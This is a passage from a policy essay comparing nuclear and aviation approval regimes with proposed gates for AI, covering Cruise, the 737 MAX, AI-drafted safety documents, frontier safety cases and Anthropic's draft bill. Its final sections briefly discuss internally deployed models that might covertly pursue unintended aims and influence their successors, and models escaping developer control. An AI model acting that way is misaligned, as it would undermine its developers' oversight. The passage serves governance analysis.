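Together these come to about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension did far more harm because it ended Cruise's driverless service and damaged its relations with every other regulator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though cost and competition also contributed to that decision.

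The department's power to suspend worked well once officials had the facts. But for at least part of the three weeks after the collision, they were judging the fleet on an incomplete account while Cruise's driverless cars kept carrying passengers.

### Independence when experts are scarce

The Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Internal assessors at a nuclear site also depend on their employer, but the British licence makes it hard for the employer to conceal their advice. The licensee must send ONR a full record of every nuclear safety committee meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give reasons. ONR can also object to a member's appointment.

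A similar rule would suit internal AI reviewers. A company could still overrule an assessor who thinks a model needs more testing, but the regulator would read the objection before deciding on release. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended something close to this for Boeing, so that employees could talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

Independent reviewers are hard to find because few people understand both neural networks and reactor protection, and several of them may have advised the supplier or hope to work for it. Excluding them all could leave a reviewer who is independent but unable to judge the evidence. It is better to use these experts as witnesses whom the regulator can question, disclose their interests, and leave the decision to someone with no stake in the result.

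### Raw evidence and supplier secrecy

The Cruise case shows the risk of relying on a company's presentation. A regulator should receive the complete recording and vehicle log in their original form, covering the period from before the incident until someone has made the vehicle safe. This prevents disputes about what officials saw in a meeting. The records are useful only if the regulator then examines them.

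ONR has strong rights to information from licensees. It can require copies of safety cases, designs and operating records, and it can specify additional tests and demand the results. These powers apply to the licensee. If a software supplier refuses to reveal how it trained a model, the licensee can't hand over records it doesn't have. ONR's remedy is to withhold release, which puts pressure on the supplier through its customer.

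The AI Act goes further on paper by letting authorities obtain the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system directly from its provider. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

Some secrecy is legitimate, since the owner of a leaked model could lose years of work and the leak could help an attacker. As one compromise, reviewers could run the model on their own test data, using a sealed computer at the supplier's premises. They would see how the model behaves on those inputs without seeing its weights. They would still need the data records to check that the supplier kept its own test images out of the training data.

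### Enough people who understand the system

ONR had 430 regulatory specialists at the end of 2024, for 36 licensed sites. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero explains that new inspectors start with a limited warrant, which excludes investigation and enforcement powers. They typically need 12 months of training and experience before an interview for a full warrant. ONR also recruits people with unusual skills from other industries and trains them as nuclear inspectors, and 54 people had qualified this way since 2021. That route looks well suited to machine-learning engineers, although training them would take time.

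A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose a regulator has ten AI specialists and each review occupies two of them for three months, so they can complete 20 reviews a year. If developers submit 30, the backlog grows by ten a year, and after two years a new applicant waits a year for a review to begin. If a minister then orders the regulator to complete 30 a year, each review must be cut from three months to two. Training five more specialists would let the regulator complete 30 a year without shortening any review.

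Enforcing a gate takes the right expertise as well as enough staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, even though the MAX's main assumption failed in that area. An AI team with only machine-learning engineers could repeat this mistake.

### A credible power to say no

If a hospital or power station can't operate without its AI, switching the AI off could be more dangerous than leaving it on, so a regulator may be unable to use its legal power to order a shutdown. ONR can defer a prohibition notice for this reason, for instance when stopping a chemical process abruptly would create new risks. A working fallback therefore protects the plant and leaves the regulator free to act. Before approving an AI, reviewers should ask for a demonstration that the site can run without it.

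Penalties also have to outweigh the gain from concealment. Suppose hiding a fault saves a company $100 million by avoiding delays, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out. A fine of $2 million has an expected cost of $200,000. To remove the financial incentive, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Few fines are that large, but suspending a product can cost the company as much.

When suspension seems too drastic, a regulator can limit growth instead. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA barred Boeing from raising production above 38 aircraft a month until its quality control improved. A regulator could restrict an AI system in the same way, by capping the number of sites that may use it until the operator corrects a fault.

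### The dispute over speed

Governments are now pressing nuclear regulators to decide faster. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made 47 recommendations in 2025, and the government accepted all of them in March 2026. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) describes a planned Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would combine decisions from several regulators. Until Parliament creates it, a "lead regulator" would do this for each project. The taskforce also said that safety cases were too long and complex and that the industry was too cautious about risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has started revising its guidance and expects to publish new safety assessment principles in December 2026.

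President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its rules within 18 months. The new rules must give the NRC no more than 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The order enforces its deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can charge, so a late review costs the agency money. A month later, Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, which led critics to question whether the agency could still refuse a project the White House wanted.

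Those who want faster approval have a serious case. Delay can harm safety if an old plant keeps running, or if workers keep entering radioactive rooms that a robot could clean. The Nimrod review found that lengthy paperwork doesn't guarantee careful thought. And when several regulators examine the same hazard one after another, much of the delay may add nothing to safety. If two regulators each need three months, working in parallel saves three months without shortening either review.

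Opponents worry that other safeguards might also be lost. 39 Essex Chambers notes that risks that would stop a licence application today might become acceptable, and warns against abandoning caution altogether. The 737 MAX case lends this concern some support. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing was under intense pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and that its efforts to cut costs and keep to schedule jeopardised safety.

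Whether a reform that speeds up approval is dangerous depends largely on how it saves time. *LC19* (2021), ONR's guide to inspecting construction, requires licensees to allow time for ONR's assessment in addition to their own internal review. Running the two together would be an easy way to shorten a schedule, but it would weaken the internal review. Cutting duplicate submissions or hiring more assessors would save time without that risk.

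The design of a deadline also affects safety. The clock should start when the evidence is complete and pause while the regulator is waiting for the applicant. If the deadline passes, the gate should stay closed and the regulator should have to explain the delay publicly. A fixed period is reasonable for familiar equipment because assessors know roughly how long the work takes. Nobody knows how long it would take to assess the first neural network in a reactor's protection system, so a deadline based on conventional equipment would put assessors under more pressure than they face on applications they understand better.

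## Applying gates to general-purpose models and AI tools

An assessor can test a weld-inspection model on welds, but a large language model, which produces text in response to whatever a user types, has no single function to test. An engineer might use the same model to draft a hazard analysis and to write test code. The model also isn't part of the certified product, so the approval for a reactor or an aircraft may not cover it.

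Such tools are spreading quickly. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon launched the assistant in August 2026, after developing it with bodies such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. An IEEE Spectrum article, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had received offers to bring AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted.

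### EASA's filter for tools

EASA proposes a way to decide which AI tools used by approved aviation organisations need qualification, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C has long applied much the same rule to conventional software tools.

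The filter lets an approver judge the checking instead of the model, but the checking must be complete and independent. A reviewer who reads one page in ten has not fully verified a document. Verification isn't independent if the reviewer relies on the model's summary of the evidence or on a second copy of the same model.

A language model would be difficult to qualify. Engineers qualify a conventional tool by specifying what it must do and testing a specific version, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its supplier may withdraw the version that was tested. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a drafting tool at Idaho National Laboratory that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The report is dated 27 February 2026, and the government cloud service that hosted the model planned to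 retire it on 31 March, so a qualification completed on the report's date would have been useful for about a month.

The table applies the filter to three uses. EASA wrote it for aviation, but the same reasoning works for a nuclear site.

| Use | Can people verify every output? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a safety case | Yes, if experts trace each statement to its source | No qualification while the tracing continues |
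| Writing control software | Yes, if people write the tests from the requirements | No qualification for the code writer, but qualification if the tool's own tests replace theirs |
| Summarising alarms in an emergency | No, because checking means reading every alarm | Qualification at a demanding level, or no such use |

When a model writes control software, the main danger is that it makes the same mistake in the code and in the tests. Suppose an alarm must sound when an aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground, and the model writes code that uses height above sea level. If it also writes the tests, they may use height above sea level too, and the code will pass. At an airport 5,000 feet above sea level, the alarm would never sound on landing. An engineer who wrote the tests from the requirement would probably catch the error.

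The alarm summary is the hardest to verify. If 200 alarms sound in ten minutes and the model lists the five most important, operators can confirm that those five are real. But they can't tell whether the model left out an important alarm without reading the other 195, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The same tool would be much easier to accept for writing a report the next day, when an engineer has time to check the report against the complete alarm log. A site should therefore approve each task separately, including any added later.

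### What happened when AI drafted nuclear documents

In the Idaho trial, the tool drafted one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. It searched the project's engineering documents for relevant passages and gave them to the model. Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter thought it was an acceptable first draft that could halve the time needed to produce the analysis. This saving is only an estimate, because the team had no comparable human-written chapter and nobody measured how long correcting the draft would take.

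A tired reviewer could miss these mistakes. The draft included emergency core cooling and boric acid control, which some other reactors rely on but this one did not. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the test facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Each detail would be normal elsewhere in the industry, so general knowledge of reactors is not enough to spot the errors. They match Adelard's description of failures that are hard to detect because they are plausible but wrong.

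The tool's settings also affected how much unsupported text it produced. When researchers let it draw on loosely related passages, it added common features of nuclear plants, such as secondary control centres, that had no clear basis in the project's documents. The strictest setting kept the text closer to its sources but left out useful details, including wind and snow loads. The function for checking consistency across the whole document wasn't working. Sinha Roy and colleagues attributed many of the problems to GPT-4o, which did worse than newer models in their comparison, so the error rate is probably out of date. Reviewers would still need to check for errors if they became rarer, and may look less carefully when they seldom find one.

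In a second trial, the US Department of Energy and the company Everstar used AI to produce a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. The department estimated that a team would normally need four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert reviewer found the result consistent with a first draft. The tool mostly converted safety documents that experts had already written, so the trial shows little about whether AI can do the original analysis.

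The tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a coolant normally runs at up to 300°C and must never exceed 350°C. If the application gives 350°C as the top of the operating range, the plant could run with no safety margin and still comply with its own documents.

Checking for such errors uses up some of the time saved. If an expert needs half an hour per page to trace every value to its source, 208 pages take 104 hours, which is more than two and a half working weeks. That may still be worthwhile, but a manager who schedules one day for drafting and two for review has not met EASA's condition.

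A department spokesperson also valued the tool's ability to find missing or inconsistent information across documents. This use passes the filter more easily because a false warning takes an engineer a few minutes to check, and a missed inconsistency leaves the documents no worse than before, as long as people keep making their own checks.

### What nuclear regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have been clearer about how they use AI than about what they will accept from applicants. The NRC's list of possible uses includes reviewing licence renewals and applications to raise a reactor's power, preparing inspections and writing first drafts. Basia Sall, one of its AI officials, said in June 2026 that the technology was shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

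Salisbury CND's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025) summarises a New Civil Engineer report that ONR, in Britain, was considering "AI-enhanced drafting" of safety assessments as part of the review of its assessment principles. Adelard has advised ONR that the industry needs agreed principles for using AI to generate safety-case evidence. An industry strategy from the Nuclear Institute also calls for guidance on generative AI in technical documents and safety cases. In the United States, the Department of Energy's team wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. Until such guidance exists, an applicant should tell the regulator which passages AI drafted and how people checked them.

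If an applicant and a regulator use similar AI models, the models may have the same blind spots. The applicant's model could leave a hazard out of a safety analysis, and the regulator's could fail to flag the omission. The regulator's tools should therefore pass the same filter as the applicant's. EASA suggests that aviation authorities start by finding out where AI is already in use, including in their own work.

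### Safety cases for frontier models

Some developers have adopted safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

Safety cases are attractive because they don't depend on a detailed technical standard, and frontier models have no established one. They also make developers set out their reasoning where outsiders can challenge it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that frontier models fit the usual definition of a safety-critical system in some settings, because their failure could kill people. Safety cases have already spread from the nuclear industry to fields as different as healthcare and high-rise buildings.

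Feakins and colleagues nevertheless argue that frontier safety cases have left out much of the established method. Work on an ordinary safety case begins during design and continues until the system is retired. Frontier developers tend to write theirs after training to justify a release, and they tend to rely on tests that found no dangerous capability. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made choices that reduced the danger rather than because test aircraft haven't crashed. The equivalent choices for a language model would include decisions made during training to limit what the model can do with biological or chemical weapons.

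They also found a published template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting them. A reader of such a case can't tell why passing those tests would rule out every new attack.

Their criticism is persuasive because developers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, and that justification no longer applies if developers drop the techniques those industries use. But nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases reduce accidents in those industries, so following their methods more closely might not be enough. Feakins and colleagues' own example also builds on theoretical sketches rather than a real developer's records. And developers have much less control over which abilities a model acquires in training than an engineer has over the thickness of a turbine blade.

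The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would rather developers focus on collecting evidence than on writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about confirmation bias, which is Leveson's main objection to safety cases in general.

A harder problem is specifying the use and setting that a safety case covers. Developers can do this for the weld model, but a general-purpose model may have millions of users with different aims, who can connect it to software its developer has never seen. Developers therefore often limit the safety case's claim to particular harms, for example by arguing that the model cannot help with a serious cyberattack. That claim can become false without any retraining if users find better prompts or give the model better tools.

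A narrow claim also doesn't cover most ordinary failures. A developer could have an excellent case that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, but the model could still confuse a safety limit with an operating range. A power station that uses the model therefore needs a separate argument that the model is safe for the station's task.

### Who has to prove what

A company must satisfy the regulator before it can start a reactor or sell an airliner. If the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator withholds approval. A confidential draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would do nearly the opposite for frontier models. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026.

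Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could not block a release.

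The draft is narrower than the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, which offered lawmakers several options. Under one, an agency could seek a ban on further releases if a developer's outside evaluation was missing or inadequate. The agency would need to prove only that the developer had not done the required work, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe is near.

| | Reactor or aircraft | Anthropic's June option | Anthropic's October draft |
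|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The developer, by applying | An agency, after finding a violation | The Commerce Department, by going to court |
| What they must show | The product meets the safety requirements | An evaluation was missing or inadequate, or found a significant risk | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| If nobody knows whether the product is safe | It stays out of use | The agency can act if the evaluation was inadequate | It stays in use |

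The last row matters most for new models, because good evidence about them is often missing. If experts think a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within two years, its developer could hardly call it safe, but a government lawyer would also struggle to call the catastrophe imminent.

The main reason to put the burden on the developer is that it has the model, the training records and the staff who know them. It also profits from the release, so it has an incentive to produce the evidence quickly. And some releases can't be undone. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, for instance, a court order can't recall every copy.

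Those who prefer court control worry that officials could use a power to refuse approval to punish companies the government dislikes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models on national security grounds, and the company disabled both for all customers the next day, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic's framework also notes that independent evaluation is immature. Aviation and nuclear regulators can draw on decades of accidents and tests to decide what is safe enough. A licensing body for frontier models would have no comparable standard, and might refuse too much or decide arbitrarily.

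Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, with no standards or licences. A court would decide whether to block a model "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

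Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording in its draft bill that overrides state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law.

An appeal or court review can protect against abuse even if the government acts before proving its case. In Britain, a nuclear prohibition notice stays in force while the dutyholder appeals. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic's June framework similarly proposes a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A judge could then stop an arbitrary order within weeks, without leaving a dangerous model in use in the meantime.

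### Use inside the developer before release

A gate at public release may come too late, because developers first use their most advanced models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice "internal deployment" and warns that an internal model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public one, and may help build its successors. If such a model covertly pursued aims its developers didn't intend, it could influence the next model before any outsider had examined either.

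Other industries regulate this stage rather than leaving it to the developer. Stix and colleagues reviewed rules including those on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals, pesticides, research on reactors and experimental aircraft. Recurring themes included risk assessments, disclosure of safety information and limits on who inside the organisation may use the material.

Stix and colleagues found in 2025 that governance of internal use appeared to be absent for AI. New laws might not always be necessary, because "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of the more than 20 legal texts they examined. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to report at least every six months on any internal model that is substantially riskier than their public ones. These reports would be useful to a regulator, but they would not act as a gate, because staff could use a model for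 months before the report appears.

Stix and colleagues propose that developers test a model for covert misbehaviour before using it internally, restrict access according to need, and set up a board to oversee these decisions. The board would resemble a British licensee's nuclear safety committee and would need similar protection. If the company could overrule the board without telling anyone outside, the board would have little power when a competitor was about to release a better model.

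*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger gates for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Developers would need a safety case to pass each checkpoint, and a board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse the training of a new model or an expansion of a system's permissions. Gating permissions makes sense because they can change within hours and without a public release. For example, a model that could only suggest code might be allowed to run it, and then to start training runs. However, the government would both develop the models and give the board its authority, so the board's independence would depend on how firmly Congress protected it.
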